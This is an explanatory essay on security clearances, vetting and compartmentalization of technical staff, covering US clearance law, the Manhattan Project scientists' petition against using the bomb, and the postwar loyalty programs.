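# Vetting, Security Clearances and Compartmentalization of Technical Staff on Sensitive Projects

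## What a technical veto is, and how clearances and compartments work

Governments and companies mainly use vetting, security clearances and compartmentalization to control who works on a sensitive technical project and how much each person knows. Vetting means checking a person's background, associations and conduct before and during their access to sensitive work. A security clearance is an official finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Compartmentalization divides a project so that most workers see only their own part of it. Much of modern practice is modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs.

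Governments adopted clearances and compartments to stop spies, but these tools also affect whether the people who build something can prevent its completion or use. Scientists and engineers who object to a project can refuse the work, leave, or tell outsiders about it. A collective technical veto is the power of a project's technical staff to stop or change the project by acting together in one of these ways.

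### Why rulers need their experts

The reason to think staff might hold such a power comes from a general argument about politics. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) argued that rulers draw all their power from the society they govern, through six sources: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the ability to punish). All six depend on the cooperation of other people, who can withdraw it. Even to punish people, a ruler needs the cooperation of police and soldiers.

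Sharp thought withdrawal was difficult because people must refuse in large numbers, keep refusing under punishment, and act through groups. Where they have no independent organization, he wrote, rulers can deal with them "one by one". How far a refusal thwarts a ruler depends on how many people and institutions take part and how much the ruler needs them.

A government can lose thousands of clerks and carry on, but a weapons program may depend on a few dozen experts who understand one difficult component. If those experts stop working, the weapon won't be finished even if everyone else obeys. The argument applies less well to laboratories than to populations, though. Unlike a dictator, who cannot replace a population, an employer can often hire a new engineer. The staff of a secret project also usually chose to be there, many because they believed in it.

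### Four conditions

Sharp's argument, applied to a single project, suggests four conditions for a collective technical veto. The list is for comparing the cases that follow and does not come from Sharp or any other scholar.

1. The staff must know what the project is for. Someone who machines a part without knowing what it belongs to has nothing to object to.
2. They must be able to confer. Otherwise each objector has to guess whether anyone else shares the objection.
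3. They must be willing to refuse, often at the price of a career and sometimes of their liberty.
4. They must be hard to replace, or the project simply goes on without them.

A strike needs all four. Exposure needs less, because one well-placed person can sometimes do it alone.

Vetting affects how willing the staff are to do the work, because officials use it to decide who joins and can later use it to remove people. Compartments limit what staff know and whom they can confer with, since some are not told the purpose of the work and others are forbidden to compare notes. Staff also accept secrecy duties in writing before they see anything, which restricts them from speaking out. An employer can make the wider workforce easier to replace by setting up a separate cleared unit with its own staff, because the contested work then no longer needs the wider workforce's cooperation.

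Clearances and compartments may make it harder for staff to organize, but they can also give staff leverage by making them harder to replace. An employer that loses a cleared specialist needs a successor who has the same skill and is eligible for a clearance, and that person must wait for an investigation. Compartments can have a similar effect when only a handful of people know how a component works.

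### How an American clearance works

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. According to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the research institute RAND developed for the US government, the applicant must be a US citizen, and a government agency must sponsor the application because the job requires access to classified information. Employees of private contractors get this sponsorship through their employer.

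The clearance process has up to six steps. It begins with a conditional job offer and sponsorship. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints if the job requires them. After an initial screening, the agency may grant an interim clearance. Investigators then check records and, if the position calls for it, interview the applicant. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency, not the investigators, decides the case. People who pass enter continuous vetting, an automated, ongoing check of their records. Most agencies do not use polygraphs, but certain intelligence and law enforcement agencies may require one, sometimes with a medical or psychological evaluation.

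Adjudicators across the executive branch apply one standard, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance policy. Three of its 13 guidelines deal with loyalty: allegiance to the United States, exposure to foreign influence, and signs that a person prefers another country. Five deal with private life: sexual behavior, money, alcohol, drugs and mental health. The other five cover crime, the treatment of protected information, the use of computer systems, activities outside the job, and a broad category called personal conduct.

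For each guideline, the directive describes the concern, then lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may reduce the concern. For example, unpaid debts count against an applicant, but less so if they came from a layoff or a divorce and the applicant acted responsibly. The adjudicator must consider the applicant's whole life, including favorable facts, which the directive calls the whole-person concept. But concerns under a single guideline may be enough for a denial, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

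The standard leaves more room for refusing work than for speaking out. Neither refusing an assignment nor criticizing a program is among its 13 headings, so an engineer who quietly declines a task on grounds of conscience would seem to be safe, at least on paper. But the guideline on personal conduct covers unwillingness to comply with rules, disruptive behavior, the release of an employer's proprietary information, and the breach of a written commitment made as a condition of employment. Someone who leaks an internal document in protest could fall under several of these, even if the document was never classified.

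### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

Clearance levels match the levels of classified information. The government marks information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own clearance levels, the Q and the lower L. A Q clearance can give access to Top Secret information and the most sensitive Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons design and related matters. According to ClearanceJobs' *Navigating DOE Security Clearance Appeals* (2025), the department maintains clearances for about 90,000 people and runs its own process under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, though it too follows SEAD-4.

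Some information requires further approval beyond a clearance. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, concerns intelligence sources and methods, and a person needs separate approval for each compartment. Special access programs similarly restrict access to particular projects, including weapons projects.

People with the right clearance level and approvals still need a specific reason to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines a clearance as a finding of eligibility, which does not by itself give access to classified material. President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, in the Federal Register (1995), also requires a need-to-know, meaning that the person's own task calls for the information. The holder must sign a nondisclosure agreement as well. Two physicists with identical clearances and adjoining offices may therefore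 have no right to discuss their work with each other. This rule keeps a spy in one office from learning about the work in the next, but it also makes it hard for the two physicists to discover that they have the same concern.

Access depends more on the job than on the person. Walsh and colleagues note that a clearance may become inactive when its holder moves to a position that does not need it, although eligibility remains valid for a set period. The duty of secrecy continues after the holder leaves, so a scientist who resigns in protest immediately loses access to the project but is still not allowed to describe the classified part of it in public.

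### Suspension and appeal

An agency can suspend a person's access before deciding whether they did anything wrong. Under the Energy Department's rule in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, a local security official must act quickly on damaging information about a clearance holder. After a local manager refers a case to headquarters, a director there normally has 30 days to open a formal review, grant access, or choose another course. If an interview or other inquiry does not resolve the matter favorably, the person can have a hearing and an administrative review, according to the department's *Personnel Security Hearings*. Employees of the department's contractors have the same rights.

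Suspension comes before the ruling, which matters for a veto because a suspended engineer cannot do the work or take part in classified discussions of it while the case runs. A favorable ruling months later does not restore that time. SEAD-4 requires agencies to offer the review proceedings available under Executive Order 12968, but it states that it creates no right to review enforceable against the government.

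### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

The leading case on what courts may do about a lost clearance involved Thomas Egan, a laborer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had misread the form, and that alcohol had not been a problem for him for three years. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy could not reassign him there and dismissed him. The dismissal took effect before the Navy's appeals board had ruled on the clearance.

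Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. Everyone agreed that the board could hear the case, but they disputed whether it could decide if the Navy had been right to deny the clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board could review only whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps.

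Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion starts from the premise that no one has a "right" to a clearance and that granting one is discretionary. The decision is a prediction of how a person might behave under pressure, not a judgment of character, and it may rest on facts unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun reasoned that an outside body without expertise cannot judge whether such a prediction was sound or how much risk is acceptable. He conceded, quoting an earlier case, that clearance decisions are "an inexact science at best", and treated this as a reason to leave them to the agency. The same uncertainty could as easily be a reason to review them.

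The scope of the ruling is still disputed. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, pointed out that the case began as a question about what Congress had meant in a statute, although officials often cite it to support broad and even unchecked presidential power. According to the opinion, courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could allow more review. Courts have seldom examined the merits of a clearance denial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes the question of whether they may hear a claim that a denial violated the Constitution as "a recurring source of confusion."

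A current lawsuit by Mark Zaid tests that point. Zaid is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and other government employees, and he needs a clearance to handle their classified material. President Trump revoked it by memorandum in 2025, and Zaid sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, a federal district judge blocked the revocation in December 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for Zaid's choice of clients. The judge held that courts may review how the government revokes a clearance even if they may not second-guess a security judgment. The government could still revoke Zaid's clearance for other reasons through normal agency procedures (Associated Press, 2025).

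The government appealed. At the hearing on May 14, 2026, its lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's revocation of a clearance, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. After the hearing, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that filed a brief for Zaid, listed the case as awaiting decision. The case matters to cleared engineers partly because someone who wants to expose a classified program lawfully may need a lawyer with a clearance, and the government can revoke that clearance too.

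### Security and discipline

The security case for these tools is strong. A weapon design or the name of an informant loses much of its value once an adversary has it, and punishing the leaker does not restore that value. Governments therefore have to judge people in advance and on incomplete evidence. Many of the questions that seem intrusive are about debts, hidden conduct and relatives abroad, which a foreign intelligence service could use to tempt or threaten someone. Compartments limit the loss when the judgment turns out to be wrong. A spy in one part of a project cannot hand over the rest, and a leak is easier to trace when few people knew the secret. Compartments also limit the damage from loyal staff who are careless or being blackmailed. A state that gave up these tools to keep its engineers free to organize would greatly help its adversaries.

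It is also reasonable to suspect that the same tools discipline staff, even if no one conspires to use them that way. An official who wants to be rid of a troublesome scientist may well find it easier to question the scientist's clearance than to defend a dismissal on the merits. Doubt counts against the scientist, access can stop before any hearing, the scientist may lose the job as a result, and a court will probably not review whether the decision was right. Colleagues who understand this may keep quiet without being threatened.

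Recent events are evidence that a president will use clearances against opponents. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) describes a March 2025 presidential order requiring every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of named people, including Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joseph Biden. These three are politicians and Zaid is a lawyer, so the episode is much weaker evidence about what happens to engineers.

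Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two uses apart, because a suspension looks the same whether the cause was a foreign contact or a critical memo, and the file that would show the reason may be secret. The most useful clues are what the agency knew and when it acted. If officials had known about a scientist's old associations for years and acted only after the scientist opposed a program, the security explanation is less convincing.

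## The Manhattan Project: divided knowledge and the petition against using the bomb

The US Army took over atomic research from civilian scientists in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who had been directing the Army's construction at home, including the Pentagon, took command that autumn. At its peak, in late 1944 and early 1945, the project employed more than 160,000 people, according to Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*. Most did not know they were helping to make a bomb. In July 1945 about 150 scientists who did know signed petitions asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first announcing surrender terms or demonstrating the weapon. The petitions never reached Truman, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

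### A project in pieces

Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the bomb project's compartmentalization to the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that began organizing weapons research in 1940. The committee's leaders seem to have adopted the practice partly to convince the Army and Navy that academics could keep secrets. Groves then extended it to almost everything the project did.

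According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the Army's rules called for small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one who saw one part could easily infer the whole. Suppliers had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. Workers at one of the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, received a plausible but false account of what they were making.

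Badge colors showed how much each person was allowed to know. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Leading scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. No one could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Officials also used code names. Plutonium was 94, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico was Site Y, and Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the research in Chicago, was A. H. Comas.

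In 1943 Groves placed undercover counterintelligence agents in the project's offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and searched suspects' records. Other agents watched suspects outside work, posing as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers. An employee who wanted to find out whether others shared a doubt could not tell whether an agent was listening.

It is uncertain how many of the 160,000 knew the project's purpose. Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, a profile of Goldberg and his research, reported that only Groves and his secretary knew the project's full scope. But a person could know that the goal was a bomb without knowing the full scope. In August 1945, the Oak Ridge newspaper claimed that hardly anyone had known what the project was about. Howard Gest, then a young chemist at Oak Ridge, later called this claim a "ridiculous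 mythology" in his memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Those who knew were probably a small minority of the whole workforce but a large share of the scientists in the research laboratories.

Groves applied the same rule to Congress. Until early 1944 the project used money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers, so he did not have to explain it to legislators. After that, officials briefed a few congressional leaders, who told almost none of their colleagues. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*, project leaders thought Germany probably could not stop the bomb, but they feared that Congress could by cutting the project's funds or forcing a public debate. A scientist who wanted to alert a legislator would have found very few who knew what the project was.

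### Oppenheimer's bargain

Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, was the main exception. Groves first planned to run it as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, was still recruiting, and many of the people he approached objected strongly. Groves backed down, though he reserved the right to impose the plan later. This may be the project's clearest success of collective pressure, and it came while Groves still had to persuade the scientists to join.

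Oppenheimer wanted free discussion inside the laboratory and accepted tight controls around it in return. He set out the terms in a memo of 21 June 1943, which Wellerstein describes as an attempt to find a middle ground between the open exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's compartmentalization. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, people could read documents that would help them work better or keep secrets better. Group leaders could give access to particular facts, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke.

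Oppenheimer also started a technical colloquium, which soon met every week. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed some of this information.

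Guards and two fences enclosed the technical area at Los Alamos, censors read personal mail from December 1943, and for a long time residents could leave the vicinity only in an emergency. An agreement of June 1943 named the people who could exchange information with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which developed the reactors for making plutonium, and barred them from discussing weapons or timetables. The scientists at Los Alamos could therefore discuss their work freely with each other but hardly at all with colleagues elsewhere.

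### Delays and leaks

The physicist Leo Szilard was the most persistent critic of compartmentalization. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that first alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He argued that the facts showing that enough uranium-235 could be produced for a bomb were held in different compartments, and nobody had put them together.

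No one can check that claim, and Szilard had long resented the system, but others also objected to it. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that the security policy depressed him and saying he would be more useful to the war effort elsewhere. Quist accepts that compartmentalization caused a significant delay in at least one instance. Groves believed it made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. James Franck, another physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had needed to be strict, but said the restrictions had wasted talent and time.

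Information still leaked. The project's official history, as summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, records more than 1,500 leak investigations, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. Investigators traced several sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a Bible college's pamphlet, which they judged harmless. The usual penalty for an employee was a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

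These figures reflect how hard officials looked for leaks as much as how much information escaped. The most important leaks do not stand out in them because investigators did not discover the Soviet spying at Los Alamos until after the war. The spies there included Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both cleared scientists. Groves could fairly have said that the most damaging leaks came from the laboratory where he had allowed the most discussion.

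### The essential and the expendable

Groves was willing to override his own security officers when he needed someone badly enough. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes for years, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had been Communists. In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Pash saw three options: replace Oppenheimer at once, train a deputy to take over from him, or call him to Washington and tell him that the government knew about his associations and would tolerate no leaks.

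Pash recommended the meeting in Washington. He reasoned that Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his career and reputation, and he proposed two bodyguards who would also watch him. In July Groves ordered the clearance issued "without delay", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared Oppenheimer. The associations Groves had set aside came up again at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing.

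Officials had made a similar exception a year earlier. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, who then headed the government's wartime research office, overrode the Navy. In a reply quoted by Wellerstein, Bush argued that it could be safer to bring a doubtful scientist into the work, under an oath of secrecy and observation, than to leave him outside and free to talk. If the bomb came close to success, he thought, it might be wise to do this with nearly every physicist in the country who knew the subject.

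People the project could spare did not get this treatment. In 1943 counterintelligence officers concluded that several employees of the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information to the Soviet Union through the Communist Party. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them. That year it drafted Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz, a young Berkeley physicist and union activist who had been a student of Oppenheimer's. Lomanitz denied spying, and prosecutors never charged him with it.

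The union, the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians (FAECT), was trying to organize the laboratory's staff. Officials had some reason to worry about it. Oppenheimer told Pash in August 1943 that a FAECT official had recruited a friend of his as a go-between for the Soviets, though it now seems unlikely that the friend passed on any secrets. FAECT stopped organizing at the laboratory for the rest of the war after the government appealed to the leaders of its parent federation, the CIO. The staff lost the one independent organization through which they might have acted together. Gene Sharp, whose account of political power rests on people's ability to refuse in groups, would have considered this a serious loss.

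Szilard was neither essential nor expendable. In a January 1942 draft letter to Compton, he noted that neither he nor Enrico Fermi, the project's leading experimental physicist, was cleared for all of the uranium work. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to sign it, and Szilard stayed in Chicago.

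### Rotblat leaves in silence

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. His doubts grew at a dinner in March 1944. According to a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat recalled Groves saying there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat then resigned and returned to England, as he recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive.

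Security officers suspected Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. They showed Chadwick a thick file alleging that Rotblat had arranged his return to England with a contact in Santa Fe, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash disarmament conferences that quotes his 1985 article. His belongings disappeared on the train journey home. Rotblat told the Italian journalist Stefania Maurizi, in *Il mio no all'atomica*, that the authorities let him go on condition that he tell no one why he was leaving. This story rests mainly on what Rotblat said decades later, but he told it consistently.

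Because of the condition, his colleagues did not learn that he had quit on grounds of conscience or that news about Germany had prompted him. Rotblat said that this news was confidential and that the other scientists did not have it. For people who had joined to beat Hitler to the bomb, it was perhaps the most important fact that the project kept from them.

Germany's surrender in May 1945 is a rough test of how much difference that news would have made. Everyone at Los Alamos then knew there would be no German bomb, yet Rotblat remained the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds, and Goldberg found that the work sped up. But the bomb was nearly finished by May, and a scientist who had heard the news in December would have had more time to reconsider.

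### The Franck Report and the Chicago poll

The most organized dissent came from Chicago, where scientists had solved their main problems and had time to think about what would follow. In June 1945 a committee led by Franck and including Szilard called for a demonstration of the bomb before any military use. The Franck Report went to the Scientific Panel that advised Stimson's Interim Committee, which recommended how to use the bomb. The panel's members were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory.

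They rejected the idea, writing that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also told the committee that their colleagues disagreed, and described both sides. So before Szilard had collected any signatures, officials knew that some of the scientists objected.

In July Compton had the Chicago staff polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported that section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who put the number of their choice in an envelope. The 150 people who took part were about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

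| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
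| Make a public demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite this result in their favor. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's day-to-day administration under Groves, added the responses for the two most popular forms of use in Japan and found that 61 percent supported using the bomb there in a military setting. Critics of the bombing added the responses for the two options that offered Japan a chance to surrender after a demonstration, and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration first. The wording helps explain the disagreement, because "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping a bomb on an empty island or on a naval base.

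Nichols overstated support for the existing plans when he cited the poll, because the plans included no demonstration and only 15 percent chose unrestricted use. But the poll is also poor evidence of opposition to the bomb itself, since about 87 percent chose an option that allowed its full use. Most of them chose to allow this only if Japan refused to surrender after a demonstration.

### The petition and its route

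Szilard wanted the scientists to go on record, though he did not think a petition would change the decision. His first version, dated 3 July, asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it, according to the introduction to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. In a cover letter of 4 July to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, he compared scientists who kept quiet with the Germans condemned for not protesting against the Nazis.

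Szilard then softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed it. They ranged from technicians and research assistants to the director of the biology division and Eugene Wigner, one of the project's leading theorists.

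Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge. At least 67 people there signed a version that asked for a demonstration first, and more might have signed if the military had not stopped it from circulating. Officers objected that the petition hinted the bomb was almost ready, which was indeed secret, though many of the people reading it already knew.

Events at Los Alamos are less clear. Szilard had asked Edward Teller, a physicist and fellow Hungarian, to collect signatures there. According to one later account, Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest concluded that Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it. Teller also blamed Oppenheimer and said he was ashamed to have given in. But in his letter to Szilard at the time, which Wellerstein reproduces, Teller wrote that he did not feel entitled to object to how the military used the weapon, and that using it in combat might even be the best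 way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

Groves was meanwhile looking for a way to punish Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, to ask about a conversation Cherwell might have had with Szilard in 1943. If Szilard had mentioned secrets, Groves could have accused him of violating the Espionage Act, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, which reproduces the letters. The inquiry led to no charges against Szilard.

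Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July in an envelope addressed to Truman and asked that only the person who opened the president's mail open it. Compton passed it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put it in a secret file.

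Two documents that Gest found in the archives show how officials thought about sending the petition papers to the president. In one, Nichols recommended sending them "with the proper comments", hoping this would encourage scientists with political ideas to keep to official channels. In the other, a May 1946 memo, Army captain Gordon Arneson explained why no one had sent them. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was out of the country.

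Truman was still in Germany, at the Potsdam conference, when the petition reached Stimson's office. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) also places Stimson in Europe at the time. Gest's memoir is inconsistent on this, but his discussion of Arneson's memo dates Stimson's return to 30 July. If that date is right, Stimson was back in the country and able to read the petition.

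After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it classified Secret. Szilard asked for a written reason. An officer replied that he could not speak for Groves but assumed the concern was that readers might infer dissension in the project that might have slowed the work. That concern is about the project's reputation and has little to do with protecting a weapon. The petition remained classified until 1958.

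Officials may have punished the signers for the petition. Gene Dannen, who transcribed it, found two later lists in the same file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates when they left the project. He inferred that officials used the lists to retaliate. The museum reports that few signers went on working on weapons, because many could not get clearances and others no longer wanted to. It is hard to say how much of this was punishment without knowing how many signers applied for clearances and why officials refused them.

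### Did compartments defeat the scientists?

Compartmentalization kept the number of signatures down. As the museum points out, only people who knew what they were making could consider signing. About one in a thousand of the project's employees signed. The share was far higher in Chicago, where the scientists knew the purpose and could talk to one another. Seventy people at the laboratory signed, and Daniels's turnout figure implies an academic staff of about 225 in the sections he polled. Gest also remembered that the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos that summer, from which Szilard concluded that a test was near, and that the ban made it harder to coordinate with the people preparing it.

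But Los Alamos is difficult to explain in this way. Its scientists knew more about the bomb than anyone else and could discuss it at Oppenheimer's colloquium, yet they protested least. Some had heard of the petition. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought it was a good idea but believed the military had already made up its mind. Most of her colleagues may have supported using the bomb, or may have been too busy finishing it to think about the question. Their silence is weak evidence for either explanation, because Teller never circulated the petition and no one polled the scientists there.

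Officials could also ignore the scientists, however many signed. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and opposed using the bomb without warning. He also argued to Truman in person that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary, with no visible effect. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. If Truman's memory was accurate, a petition delivered on time would have contained little he had not already considered.

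The final petition was dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test in New Mexico, and it did not threaten to stop work. By then the signers had little work left to withhold, because Chicago had already delivered most of what the project needed from it. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Goldberg emphasized that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. By August the plant at Hanford, Washington, was making enough plutonium for three bombs a month, and a strike by physicists in Chicago would not have stopped production.

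A refusal to work on the bomb would have had the best chance of succeeding at Los Alamos in 1943 or 1944, when the bomb did not yet work and its designers were still hard to replace. But most of the designers then believed they were racing Germany. Compartmentalization helped preserve that belief for a few months after Chadwick had told Rotblat it was false, and this was probably its largest contribution to preventing such a refusal. By the summer of 1945, a protest was already likely to fail, and compartmentalization mainly made it smaller and slower.

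## The Truman loyalty program and the Oppenheimer hearing

During the war, Groves could decide for himself which scientists were worth the risk. After the war, Congress and two presidents wrote rules for judging the loyalty of all federal employees, and tightened them in 1950, 1951 and 1953. Officials applied these rules mostly to people who held no important secrets. In the most famous case, Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, less than five years after he advised the government not to build the hydrogen bomb.

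### From loyalty to security

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb project from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Section 10, in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), required the FBI to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the person could see nuclear weapons data. "Associations" meant that a scientist's friends and relatives counted from the start. After the investigation, the commission had to determine that access would not endanger the common defense or security. People who had worked on the Manhattan Project could keep their access while the FBI investigated them.

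President Truman worried about a witch hunt, but in March 1947 he extended loyalty checks to every civilian employee of the executive branch. Several spy cases had alarmed the public, and the Republicans had just won Congress. Handler (2026) argues in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* that the pressure for a purge came mainly from legislators who distrusted a bureaucracy built up under Democratic presidents.

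Under the order (Truman Library, *Executive Order 9835*), an agency could dismiss someone if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the person was disloyal. Accused employees had a right to written charges, a hearing, a lawyer and an appeal. But agencies could suspend them at any time, and investigators could withhold the names of informants. Evidence of disloyalty included "sympathetic association" with any group the Attorney General had listed as subversive. The list became public that December, according to Goldstein's *Prelude to McCarthyism* (2006), and the Attorney General gave the groups no hearing before listing them.

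Rackow's *The Federal Loyalty Program* (1961) traces how the rules then tightened. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Congress let the heads of eleven sensitive agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, suspend employees summarily on security grounds. Until April 1951, an agency needed reasonable grounds for believing a person disloyal. Truman then changed the test so that "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty was enough. The State Department had repeatedly cleared the diplomat John Service before a review board applied the new test and found against him.

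President Eisenhower replaced the program in April 1953 with *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953), which required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The order's grounds for removal included drunkenness, mental illness, dishonesty, "sexual perversion" (which officials used against gay employees) and anything that might expose a person to blackmail. A government commission later explained that a loyal American could still be a security risk if, for example, he talked too freely when drunk, according to the press report *Security Report Urges Revamping of U.S. Program*. Eisenhower also abolished the central board that had heard appeals.

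Most bomb designers worked for contractors, so the Atomic Energy Commission vetted them under its own program. That program covered about 80,000 people in the mid-1950s, compared with 2.3 million under Eisenhower's order, according to a bar association report that Rackow cites. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court limited the order, ruling that agencies could use the summary procedure only against people in sensitive positions. The ruling protected Cole, a food and drug inspector, but not people who worked with secrets.

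### How many people lost their jobs

Counts of the people affected differ widely, partly because they cover different years and because some include people who left before a ruling. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported an early tally by the Attorney General, and The Press' *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951) gave the review board's figures up to April of that year. The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956) counted suspensions. Portside gives the journalist Clay Risen's totals for the whole Truman program. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes an estimate that also covers most of Eisenhower's first term.

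| Source | Period | People checked or covered | Removed | Resigned or withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Early count | About 2.1 million | 59 recommended for dismissal | 883 |
| The Press | 1947 to April 1951 | Not given | 308 dismissed | 3,103 |
| The Harvard Crimson | 1947 to 1952 | 4.3 million | 414 suspended | Not given |
| Portside | Truman program | 4.76 million | 560 dismissed | 6,828 |
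| Truman Library | 1947 to 1956 | Over 5 million | About 2,700 dismissed | About 12,000 |

Far more people left than were formally dismissed, according to every source that counts both. By Risen's figures, the government dismissed about one person for every 8,500 checks. But the FBI opened full investigations in 26,236 cases, and more than a quarter of those people resigned, withdrew their applications or lost their jobs. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, and others may have had something to hide. Handler accepts that dismissals were surprisingly rare but notes that many officials resigned rather than answer questions about their politics.

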